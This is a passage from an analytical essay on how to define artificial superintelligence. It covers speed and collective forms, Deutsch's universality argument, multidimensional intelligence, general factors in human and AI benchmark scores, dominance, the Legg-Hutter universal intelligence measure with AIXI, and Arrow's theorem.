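| Working memory and memorisation | Keeping far more in mind at once, and memorising large parts of the internet | Possibly quality |
| Running on any suitable hardware | Moving to a faster computer, or spreading over several | Speed and collective |
| Exact copying | Duplicating a system together with everything it has learned, and pausing or restoring it | Collective |
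| Sharing experience | Letting many copies learn from what each one did | Collective |

Bostrom notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. At the speed of neurons, anything a person does in under a second can involve at most a hundred or so steps in sequence. The brain makes up for its slow parts by using billions of them at once, so the difference in speed doesn't mean that a machine would think ten million times faster.

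Genewein and colleagues note that an AI system can't always learn to make good decisions from a record of what another system did. Besides such records, nearly identical copies can exchange the raw adjustments that learning makes to their networks.

Only memory has much to do with quality. People can hold about four or five items in working memory, and Bostrom suggests that a mind with far more room might grasp at a glance relationships that people have to work through piece by piece. But better equipment could also reduce quality. Genewein and colleagues report an argument by Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, that people form deep, simplified models of the world because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine without that limit may need such models less and so may never form them. Genewein and colleagues also observe that training on human writing seems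 to pass on at least some of them.

Most of the list therefore supports speed and numbers. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, would not be ASI, even though no single system would be smarter than a human.

### Whether people can already understand everything

David Deutsch, a physicist who founded quantum computing, thinks a machine could surpass people only in speed and memory. His argument, which he made in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel titled *David Deutsch*, has one part about hardware and one about software.

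Deutsch says the brain is Turing-complete, which means that with enough time and memory it could run any program a computer can run. Its only hardware limits are therefore speed and memory, and people can add to both. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. He similarly argues that if some concepts need special circuits, artificial devices could do the same job. Any such circuit receives signals from the rest of the brain and sends signals back, so a device would only need to compute the same signals.

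On the software side, Deutsch holds that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be explained. He told the science writer John Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery". On this view, differences between people come from what they know and what they want to learn. Deutsch's example is his colleague Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin and has a brain capable of learning it, but will never want it enough to do the work.

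Patel pointed out that more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey, and that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQ scores, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch replied that problems so common must lie in software, and that twins might score alike because adults respond to some shared trait that researchers have not identified. His explanation of the twin scores is weak without a candidate for the trait. But even large inherited differences among people would not show that some ideas are beyond everyone.

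A bigger problem with the hardware argument is that it would apply to chimpanzees as well. If adding devices to a brain counts as overcoming its limits, a chimpanzee with enough devices could understand quantum mechanics. Deutsch more or less accepts this. He told Patel that he guessed an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone rewired it neuron by neuron. So the hardware argument can't explain why people can understand physics and apes can't, and Deutsch's case depends on the claim that the human "program" is already universal while the ape's is not. If he is right, there can't be another step like the one from chimpanzee to human, because no program can go beyond universality. Bostrom's comparison assumes that another step is possible, and the only evidence for this is that one has already occurred.

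Critics have mostly attacked the move from "in principle" to "in practice". *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) compares Deutsch's claim to saying that all Turing-complete computers are equally capable, which is false because real computers have limited memory and speed. One participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that a limit on quantity becomes a limit in kind, because a finite mind can hold only theories up to a certain size and people can't wipe and reload their brains to get around whatever is built into them. Another participant replies that people can create more memory whenever they need it. Writing and computers support that reply up to a point, but storing a theory in a library doesn't make anyone understand it.

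Suppose a proof has a trillion steps, each simple enough for a person to check in a minute. One person working without sleep would need about 1.9 million years to check it, while a machine that checked a billion steps a second would need about 17 minutes. Every step is within human understanding, as Deutsch would say, but no human will ever follow the whole proof. For anyone competing with the machine or trying to check its work, it makes little difference whether the gap is one of degree or kind. *Superintelligence 5* also describes quality superintelligence in practical terms, as the capacity for intellectual tasks that humans "just can't in practice" do.

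A related objection is that machines with more speed, more memory and the ability to pool knowledge would still do the same kinds of thinking as people, much as a crane lifts things as an arm does but with more force. Whether this is right depends on how broadly one describes the thinking. Chimpanzees also remember, plan and use tools, so one could say that a human physicist does the same kinds of thinking as a chimpanzee with better resources, but that description would leave out nearly everything of interest about the physicist.

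People who hold the equipment view also ask in what sense a result would be intelligent if the machine could not, even in principle, explain it to a person. For some results, the answer is that people can test them without understanding them. A chess engine's move can win a game even if no grandmaster sees why it works. The question is fairer for a theory of physics or a moral argument, because much of the value lies in somebody understanding it.

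### What evidence would separate the views

One informative experiment would give people a machine's discovery, the best available explanation of it, and as much time and as many tools as they wanted. If their understanding kept improving, that would favour Deutsch's view. If capable people stayed stuck for years on a short explanation made up of simple steps, that would be evidence of a difference in quality. The explanation would have to be short because failing to follow a trillion-step proof shows only that people are slow.

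Researchers could run a similar test entirely on machines by giving an older AI system a thousand times more computing time, or a thousand copies, and seeing whether it caught up with a newer one. Experience suggests that it often would not. Genewein and colleagues point out that simply adding computing power to brute-force search fails in almost every realistic domain, including chess, and that breakthroughs have come from better ways of searching. Deutsch could answer that a better way of searching is knowledge that a slower mind could learn. Researchers should therefore also teach the older system the newer one's methods. Any gap that remained would be hard to attribute to speed, numbers or knowledge.

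Both tests assume that machines can come up with new concepts, which some researchers doubt. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, Harry Collins accepts that speed, endurance and calculating power let computers make discoveries people can't, as long as they work in a closed space with clean data or fixed rules. But he argues that frontier science needs new language, which comes from taking part in a community of scientists. He counts mathematics among the closed spaces, so results such as OpenAI's 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, don't contradict his argument.

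Genewein and colleagues describe a thought experiment that would test Deutsch's claim more directly. Someone trains a modern AI system on the usual amount of text, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton, and sees whether it arrives at general relativity. They think this is highly unlikely. Success would refute the idea that such systems only recombine human concepts, but Deutsch could still maintain that people can understand whatever the system found, as they understood general relativity when Einstein discovered it.

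## Whether intelligence can be placed on one scale

A phrase like "far more intelligent than any human" seems to assume that minds can be ranked by intelligence, at least roughly. Some critics of superintelligence deny this, arguing that "smarter than humans" has no definite meaning because intelligence has many dimensions and there is no correct way to weight them. If they are right, specifying the reference group and the margin would not be enough to fix the definitions of ASI.

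### The objection, premise by premise

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made the objection in a popular essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). If intelligence had one dimension, he argues, scientists should be able to rank animals as different as parrots, octopuses and blue whales from least to most intelligent. They can't, because they have measures for many types of cognition but no single measure of intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is less capable than people in other ways. Kelly compares the ladder of intelligence to the ladder of evolution, with fish near the bottom and humans at the top. Biologists have rejected that ladder because every living species has been evolving for equally long.

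*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), by the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, gives a fuller version. Like Legg and Hutter, they treat intelligence as a capacity to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many combinations of goals and environments, and a system can do well with some and badly with others. They also count abilities that people rarely think of as intelligence, such as picking out objects in a cluttered scene, grasping with five fingers and responding to emotional cues. People seem general to themselves because they mostly attempt tasks that suit them, but they can't detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

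The second premise is about weights. Someone could list every type of task, decide how much each matters, measure a system on all of them and combine the results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that this would produce a number, but another model, about equally plausible, would produce a very different one. For example, an AI system might score 95 in mathematics and 40 at interpreting everyday scenes, while a person scores 60 and 90. With equal weights, the person leads by 75 to 67.5. If mathematics counts for 70 per cent, the AI leads by 78.5 to 69. The AI leads whenever mathematics counts for more than about 59 per cent, and no fact about the AI or the person determines what that weight should be.

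One could weight each ability by how much people need it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider this unprincipled because it favours whatever one species is good at, and they note that the human standard shifts, as it did after machines mastered chess. Their objection is fair against a measure of intelligence in general, but it has less force against definitions of ASI, since people who want to know whether machines will outdo them have good reason to ask about the tasks that people do.

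Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude, more carefully, that any single ranking would be arbitrary. Both conclusions depend on an unstated assumption that being smarter means having a higher overall total.

### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare minds by how "familiar" they are, meaning how much they resemble ours, instead of ranking them. An intelligence is outwardly familiar to the degree that it acts like us when it performs a task, and inwardly familiar to the degree that it uses the same mechanisms. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's. AI is "strange" intelligence, which combines superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman ability in others. Even within one domain, it may mix superhuman insight with mistakes few people would make.

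An image classifier might mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. On Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view, this error reveals a blind spot, as optical illusions do in people. If intelligence were a single quantity, that error alone would place the system far below a person. Their reasoning also applies to isolated successes, such as a high IQ score.

The philosopher Susan Schneider describes "savant" systems, including today's chatbots, that far exceed people in some respects and fall well short in others. She also defines a "strict AGI" as a system that behaves just like a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks, and notes that chatbots would have to become worse at some things to qualify. Superintelligence may therefore arrive without a strict AGI appearing first as a warning.

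Chilson and Schwitzgebel want to drop the whole sequence from narrow AI to AGI to superintelligence. They have a good case against using it to forecast the order in which systems will appear, but a weaker one against the definition of superintelligence. They predict that people will keep some strengths, and that savant-like systems are much likelier than one that outperforms people in virtually all intellectual tasks. Since that prediction could turn out to be false, the idea of a system that outperforms people so broadly must be meaningful. They also say that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure, a comparison that doesn't require agreement on how to weight different abilities.

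### Comparisons that need no weights

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, replied to Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. He leaves open whether machine intelligence has many dimensions, but argues that "smarter than humans" would still be meaningful if it did. His example is playing centre field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, judging pitches, hitting accurately and hitting with power. Every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at the job than Felten because each is far better at every one of these skills. Likewise, an AI that scored 95 in mathematics and 92 at interpreting scenes would score higher overall than the person in the earlier example, however the two skills were weighted.

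A reader commented that everybody knows the component skills of a centre fielder, but nobody understands the components of intelligence as well. This is true, so one can check the claim that an AI exceeds humans in every domain only against a stated list of abilities. But it is much easier to agree on a list than on how much weight to give each ability.

Kelly predicts that AI systems will exceed people in many dimensions but that no single system will do everything better, because engineers always face trade-offs and a general-purpose design can't match specialised ones. This is a claim about what engineers can build, so it already assumes that "better at everything" makes sense. It also compares general systems with specialised machines, but superintelligence only requires outperforming people. A general system could do that even if specialised machines outperformed it in every domain.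 For many calculations, a general-purpose computer is slower than a chip designed for the task but still much faster than any human.

In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that intelligence isn't a single quantity and that gains in it can run into bottlenecks. But they argue that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and people still plainly outclass chimpanzees.

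This reply doesn't require people to be better than other animals at everything. Squirrels are better at remembering where acorns are buried, but people decide whether the woods they live in are cut down. Language, planning and cooperation give people an advantage in nearly everything they compete with other animals for. Much of that advantage comes from knowledge and institutions built up over many generations, so the example is partly about power rather than individual minds. Still, it is good evidence that one kind of mind can be far ahead of another even if no scale can measure the lead, though it doesn't show whether machines will get that far ahead of people.

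The objection is more serious for arguments that treat intelligence as a number. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) argues that Bostrom switches between using "intelligence" to mean the ability to do most human cognitive tasks, a single measurable quantity, and skill at prediction and planning. His equation for an intelligence explosion needs the second meaning, because it makes a system's rate of improvement depend on its current level of intelligence. If intelligence is a bundle of abilities, no single variable can represent that level in the equation.

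A commenter replied that an AI could improve several abilities at once, which is mathematically possible if each ability speeds up progress in the other. If ability *x* improves at a rate *ay* and ability *y* at a rate *bx*, both eventually grow exponentially at a rate of √(*ab*), even though neither one is "intelligence". But this works only for abilities that help improve the system, as skill at designing chips might and skill at comforting the bereaved might not, so an explosion could leave the AI's abilities very uneven.

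### The general factor in human test scores

The choice of weights would matter much less if abilities rose and fell together. If whoever was better at one thing was better at everything, all weightings would give the same ranking. Human abilities do rise and fall together to some extent. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews the evidence, which goes back to 1904. That year, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single "general intelligence", or *g*, lay behind this.

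To measure how strong the tendency is, statisticians look for the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between test-takers. They then report what share of the total variance, or spread in the scores, it explains. In the simplest case, where every pair among *k* tests has the same correlation *r*, the share is

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*.

If ten tests each had a correlation of 0.4 with every other, their first principal component would account for 46 per cent of the variance in scores. Krakauer puts the usual figure for human tests at 40 to 60 per cent. Comparing studies requires care because the figure also depends on the number of tests, and even five completely unrelated tests would give 20 per cent.

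The general factor in human intelligence, *g*, is robust. Different sets of tests produce versions of *g* that correlate at more than 0.95, and it strongly predicts education, job performance and health. Researchers disagree about its cause. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy, but the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor also appears if each test draws on many small processes and different tests share some of them. Another theory is that abilities help each other develop during childhood. *g* accounts for only about half of the variation in test scores, so two people with the same *g* can have quite different strengths.

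### One factor in AI benchmark results

Researchers have done the same calculation for AI models, using benchmarks as the tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two early attempts. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found separate factors for language modelling, comprehension and reasoning, but in 2024, Ilić and Gignac found one dominant factor in a much larger sample.

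More recent work mostly supports a dominant factor. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes an index that combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number. It analysed the underlying data in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) covers the WILD dataset, and *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers creative tasks such as storytelling.

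| Analysis | Data | Share of variance explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 models | 33%, with two further factors |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 models, 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About 50% |
| Krakauer, 2026 | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90%, or 77% after adjusting for release date |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, 2026 | WILD | Almost 70%, with up to three factors detectable |
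| *AGC-Bench*, 2026 | 83 models, 6 creative domains | 81.5% |

Release dates inflate the correlations between AI benchmarks. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so any sample that spans several years will show strong correlations, even between unrelated abilities. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own finding of a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. Krakauer removed each benchmark's average improvement over time and still found a strong general factor.

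Krakauer also argues that the factor is weakening as companies specialise. Its share fell from 92 per cent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77 per cent among those released in the following six months. But there were only seven models in each period, so this could easily be chance. He reports that, once he removes the general factor, models that do better on some benchmarks tend to do worse on others, which he interprets as a trade-off between abilities.

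Arithmetic explains much of that pattern. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the factor, so once it is removed, each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, and a high score on one benchmark must be offset by low scores on others. This alone would produce an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. It may be more informative that competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with short programming exercises.

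Large samples can contain far fewer independent models than entries. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and pointed out that many are modified versions of a few base models. They compared six possible structures, and found that a general factor combined with a separate factor for each benchmark predicted held-out answers better than a general factor alone.

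For superintelligence, the reason a dominant factor exists matters more than its exact size. Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

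Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, much smaller component, which it calls "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. At the time, those models were unusually good at carrying out tasks on a computer, but not at vision or advanced mathematics, which fits what Anthropic had chosen to work on. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also suggests a contingent world. In such a world, a system could be superhuman at every ability developers had paid to improve and still be poor at one that nobody had trained.

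### Why a factor may not carry over

A general factor summarises differences within one population, so it misses whatever all the members share. Nearly every adult can recognise a chair from an odd angle, so that ability contributes almost nothing to human *g*, although engineers found it extremely hard to give to machines. The correlations behind a general factor also depend on causes that may not exist in other populations. Unlike people, AI models share much of their training text and have makers who work on the same popular benchmarks.

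Before comparing two groups, psychologists check for measurement invariance, meaning that a test measures the same thing in both. Human personality tests fail this check when given to AI. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which three language models took a standard questionnaire. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers did not group into the five traits found in people.

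Cognitive tests provide similar evidence. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a general factor across 156 models, but also adapted three neuropsychological tests for both people and models. On pattern-completion puzzles, people averaged about 44 per cent with strings of symbols and 81 per cent with pictures, while models did better with text than with pictures. In a search for hidden tokens, people were nearly perfect once they had a record of their earlier moves, but several models with such a record scored close to zero on the hard picture version.

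The human samples had only nine to eleven people, except for the picture-puzzle average, which came from an earlier study. Most of the models date from 2025, so the gaps have probably changed since. But if some tasks are easy for people and hard for models, while others are the reverse, no single order of difficulty fits both groups. An index built from AI results can rank AI models fairly well without giving people a meaningful place on the same scale.

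Such an index also can't establish how large a lead is. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares Epoch AI's index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in ability as the step from 115 to 130. The statistical model's assumptions determine the size of each step. A benchmark index therefore can't settle whether a system meets a definition that requires it to be "far" ahead of people.

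### Replacing generality with speed of learning

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun and colleagues accept that intelligence is not general and propose a different goal for the field. They argue that people are specialists in whatever helped their ancestors survive. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he is good only by human standards, since writing a program that beats him is not particularly hard.

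Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected, much as Deutsch would, that a brain with enough time, memory and data can learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer, as Deutsch's critics do, that real people have limited resources and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

The term "superhuman adaptable intelligence" refers to intelligence that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. It is measured by how quickly a system learns new skills. This measure is practical because a system isn't disqualified for lacking a skill it could soon learn, and evaluators don't have to test an ever-growing list of abilities.

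It does not solve the problem of weights, though. One system might learn a language in an hour and surgery in a year, while another needed a year for the language and an hour for surgery. Which of them adapts faster overall depends on how much each task counts, and on how much data and computing power each system may use. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that they have not defined "utility" or said how to determine which tasks are important, and consider the choice largely separate from their argument. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel say nobody can decide which tasks matter without being arbitrary.

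The requirement to exceed humans at any task humans can do works better, because a system that met it would be ahead of people under every weighting, for the same reason that a professional centre fielder is ahead of Felten. But it is about as broad as Good's "all the intellectual activities of any man", so a proposal meant to replace generality still requires a great deal of it. The definition also sets no time limit, so a system that needed fifty years to learn each task would satisfy it.

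## Better at everything, or better on average

Felten's example of the centre fielders shows that someone who leads in every skill is ahead however the skills are weighted. Decision theorists use a slightly looser condition, called dominance, in which one agent does at least as well as the other in every domain and better in at least one. Dominance makes "better than humans in all domains" a much more definite claim than "smarter than humans", but only once someone has settled what counts as a domain.

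### A comparison in three domains

Suppose a person scores 70 out of 100 in medical diagnosis, 60 in contract drafting and 80 in negotiation, while an AI scores 95, 90 and 20. With equal weights, the person has the higher average, 70.0 to 68.3. If negotiation counts for 30 per cent and the other two for 35 per cent each, the AI leads by 70.75 to 69.5. If diagnosis and drafting split the remaining weight equally, the person leads whenever negotiation counts for more than about 31.4 per cent.

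The average also depends on how examiners mark each test. If they marked negotiation more harshly, so that the person's 80 became 60 and the AI's 20 became 15, the person would still be the better negotiator by far, but the AI would now have the higher equally weighted average, 66.7 to 63.3.

Now suppose the AI improves to 85 in negotiation. It then leads by 25 points in diagnosis, 30 in drafting and 5 in negotiation, so its overall lead is between 5 and 30 points however the domains are weighted, as long as no weight is negative. Stricter or more lenient marking can't put the person ahead either, as long as better performances still get higher marks. But if the AI were behind in even one domain, giving that domain nearly all the weight would put the person ahead.

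Some methods of comparison use no weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) describes two that decision theorists use when someone has to choose an action without knowing the true state of the world. One judges each action by its worst result. The other judges it by its largest regret, meaning the furthest it falls short of the best available action in any state. The results below use domains in place of states and compare the person with one AI at a time.

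| Method | Person | Uneven AI | Improved AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 70.0 | 68.3 | 90.0 |
| Average with negotiation at 30% | 69.5 | 70.75 | 90.25 |
| Score in the worst domain | 60 | 20 | 85 |
| Largest shortfall (lower is better) | 30 against either AI | 60 | 0 |

The methods rank the uneven AI differently, but they all put the improved AI ahead of the person. Dominance doesn't require a big lead, since the improved AI would still dominate if it scored 81 in negotiation. A definition of superintelligence that requires machines to be "far" ahead must therefore also specify how large the lead has to be.

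### How finely to divide the domains

The improved AI's 85 in negotiation might be the average of 100 for bargaining over prices and 70 for settling family disputes, while the person's 80 is the average of 75 and 85. If these count as two separate domains, the AI no longer dominates, because the person is better at settling family disputes, although nobody's abilities have changed. Merging domains makes dominance easier. If all three domains became one, dominance would mean only having a higher average.

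Every score for a broad domain therefore includes implicit weights. Using dominance doesn't remove the problem of weights but makes it smaller, because people who disagree about whether diagnosis matters more than negotiation may still agree on what a fair test of diagnosis would include.

Dominitz and Manski describe a similar problem with the list of possible states of the world. If the list is too short, some actions wrongly appear dominated, and if it is too long, some actions that a realistic list would rule out appear worth considering. They also quote a 1967 textbook by Ferguson, who called situations where one decision rule is best in every state "rare and uninteresting".

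That remark applies more to actions than to agents. Neither an umbrella nor sunglasses is the best choice in both rain and sunshine, but an agent can look outside before choosing. Similarly, an AI that can tell whether it is facing a medical problem or a legal one can use a different method for each, so being good at one doesn't have to make it worse at the other.

### A score over every possible environment

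The finest possible division treats every environment as a domain of its own. Legg and Hutter do this in their formula for universal intelligence, and then combine the results into one weighted score:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in the set *E*.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *π* | The agent, described as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history |
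| *μ* | One environment, which includes a goal because it determines when the agent receives rewards |
| *E* | All environments that follow computable rules and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| *V*(*π*, *μ*) | The total reward that the agent can expect in that environment |
| *K*(*μ*) | The environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |
| 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) | The environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity |
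| Υ(*π*) | The agent's universal intelligence |

An environment with a ten-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a twenty-bit description has about one in a million, so the simpler environment counts roughly a thousand times as much.

Legg and Hutter base these weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone answers 10. A complicated polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but intelligence tests score 10 as correct. Dominitz and Manski object that they know of no serious foundation for believing that simple environments are more likely to be real than complex ones. Their objection to the exact weights is fair, but some weighting of this kind is unavoidable. There are infinitely many environments and only finitely many below any given level of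 complexity, so if the weights have a finite total, most very complex environments must get tiny weights.

Legg and Hutter illustrate the formula by comparing some simple agents. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because it is useless at everything except chess. A higher score goes to a crude learning program that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation, repeats that action 90 per cent of the time and otherwise acts at random. This program can't handle an environment that rewards the agent only for alternating between two actions, but a version that remembers its last two moves can.

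Both versions also fail on a playground slide where resting at the bottom earns a small reward immediately, while climbing earns nothing until the agent slides down and gets a larger reward. An agent that plans two steps ahead will climb to get the larger reward.

Legg and Hutter say they don't know how well a human would score on their formula, since much of the brain is specialised for processing what human senses detect. They suggest that some learning algorithms might do comparatively well against us. So the formula defines a scale but doesn't show where superhuman intelligence would begin on it.

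### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined in the early 2000s, has the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as a possible world, with simpler ones more probable. After each observation, it raises the probability of the environments in which that observation was likely and lowers that of the others. It then calculates the reward each plan would bring in each environment, averages these rewards, weighted by the current probabilities, and takes the first step of the best plan. It explores when what it might learn would bring more reward than it gives up, and stops once it is sure enough about its surroundings.

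Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate the complexity of every environment. Programs can approximate AIXI, but Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains in intelligence. They use AIXI as the theoretical endpoint of a continuum that runs through AGI and ASI, and say they do not use the Legg-Hutter score literally.

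Even AIXI is best only on average. Genewein and colleagues point out that it does not earn the highest reward in every environment and that a more specialised system may beat it on a particular benchmark.

### How the score depends on the programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so the weights in the formula depend on the reference machine, which is in effect a choice of programming language. Switching languages changes the length of any description by at most the length of a translation program. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a twenty-bit translator can change that weight by a factor of about a million.

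Legg and Hutter recognised this problem and expected it to be minor for highly intelligent machines, as long as the languages were simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how severe it can be without that restriction. In one possible environment, an agent receives the maximum reward forever if its first action is the right one, and nothing forever otherwise. Some language describes this environment so briefly that the environment gets 99.9 per cent of the total weight. An agent that starts with the right action then scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001, regardless of their other abilities.

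Leike and Hutter can give AIXI a score close to zero by choosing which first action is rewarded. With a more elaborate construction, they can bring the score of any computable agent, even one that does nothing, as close as they like to the maximum.

The choice of language also affects how AIXI behaves, because it determines which environments AIXI initially considers probable. Leike and Hutter describe a "dogmatic" language that makes AIXI almost certain that departing from a fixed routine would lead to zero reward forever. AIXI then follows the routine as long as it yields some reward, and never discovers that the belief is false. If the routine predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI does worse than random guessing.

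These languages are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. Their results don't show that the formula would rank a stone above a physicist under a sensible choice of language. But nobody has found a principled way to identify the natural languages. One could require short translators to and from a standard language, but someone would have to choose the standard. The result especially weakens the hope that the formula could replace human judgement about which tasks matter, and it carries more weight because Hutter co-invented the formula.

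### Why no agent wins in every environment

An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent dominates it. Leike and Hutter also prove that every agent is Pareto optimal when the comparison includes all computable environments, a result that doesn't depend on weights or languages.

To prove this, suppose a clever agent gets more reward than a foolish one in some environment. The two must then act differently in some situation. We can construct an environment that leads to that situation, then gives the maximum reward forever to an agent that does what the foolish one would do, and nothing to any other. The foolish agent gets more reward there, so the clever agent doesn't dominate it. The environment is computable because its program only has to store a finite history and one action. Leike and Hutter call such environments "buddy environments", since every agent has some that favour it.

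In an example from Legg and Hutter's paper, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Anyone who answers "yes" gets the note, so a sensible player soon says "yes" every time. The player doesn't know that the man will shoot anyone who says "yes" to the thirteenth note. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "no" to that note and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means doing what is most likely to succeed given what one knows, rather than succeeding in every case.

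The theorem therefore rules out a superintelligence that outperforms people in every computable environment, but it doesn't limit how capable a machine can become. It also applies to a chess grandmaster and a beginner. The beginner could outperform the grandmaster if someone offered a prize for the beginner's worst opening move, but the grandmaster would still be better at chess.

### Restricting the tasks to those people care about

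Dominance becomes possible again if the comparison leaves out buddy environments, which exist only to reward one particular agent. Genewein and colleagues' definition of ASI covers tasks and domains "of human interest and activity", which would hardly include paying people to blunder on the first move of a chess game. Someone has to select tasks by what they are about rather than by how complicated they are, because buddy environments can be very simple.

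Genewein and colleagues note that selecting tasks this way and excluding all others would invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees about AIXI. They also consider a softer version, which keeps every task but gives more weight to those of present or future human interest. Losing the guarantees seems to matter little for a definition of superintelligence, since nobody can build AIXI anyway. The more serious problem, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel see in any human standard, is that the standard shifts over time.

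Restricting the tasks isn't quite enough, because luck can decide a single ordinary task. Someone might guess a safe's four-digit code on the first attempt, while a far better safecracker needs a thousand attempts. But if the test uses ten thousand safes, one for each possible code, every order of guessing does equally well on average, and any remaining difference comes from skill. A domain therefore has to contain many tasks of the same kind. The scores of 70, 60 and 80 in the earlier example make sense only as averages over many such tasks.

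### Treating domains as voters

One might avoid choosing weights by counting the domains in which each side does better. The uneven AI would then beat the person two to one, although the equally weighted average puts the person ahead. This count ignores how much each side wins by, so the AI's collapse in negotiation counts as only one loss. The result also depends on how finely we divide the domains. If we split negotiation into three domains and the person won all of them, the person would win three to two.

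Another problem arises with three or more candidates. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Beyond Arrow* from MMLU, a benchmark that tests language models on 57 subjects. They compared three older models on formal logic by accuracy, response time and output length, counting shorter times and outputs as better.

| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
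| Time | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Length | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Ranking the models by which wins on most measures therefore produces a cycle and does not show which is best overall. Gordienko and colleagues searched sets of three measures that mixed accuracy and efficiency and found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

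Adding up each model's places in the rankings prevents cycles, but including another model can then reverse the order of two others. In world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 until Gordienko and colleagues added Llama 2 to the comparison. Llama 2 was the least accurate of the sixteen models, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. It therefore pushed Claude 3 Opus down a place on speed without affecting GPT-3.5, which moved ahead overall. The researchers found such reversals in 44 subjects.

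The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings avoids all such problems. His theorem applies when there are at least three candidates and a finite number of voters, at least two. The method must produce a consistent ranking from any possible combination of votes. If every voter prefers A to B, the result must rank A above B, and the order of A and B in the result must depend only on how voters rank those two. The only methods that meet all these conditions are dictatorships, in which the result always follows one voter's strict preferences.

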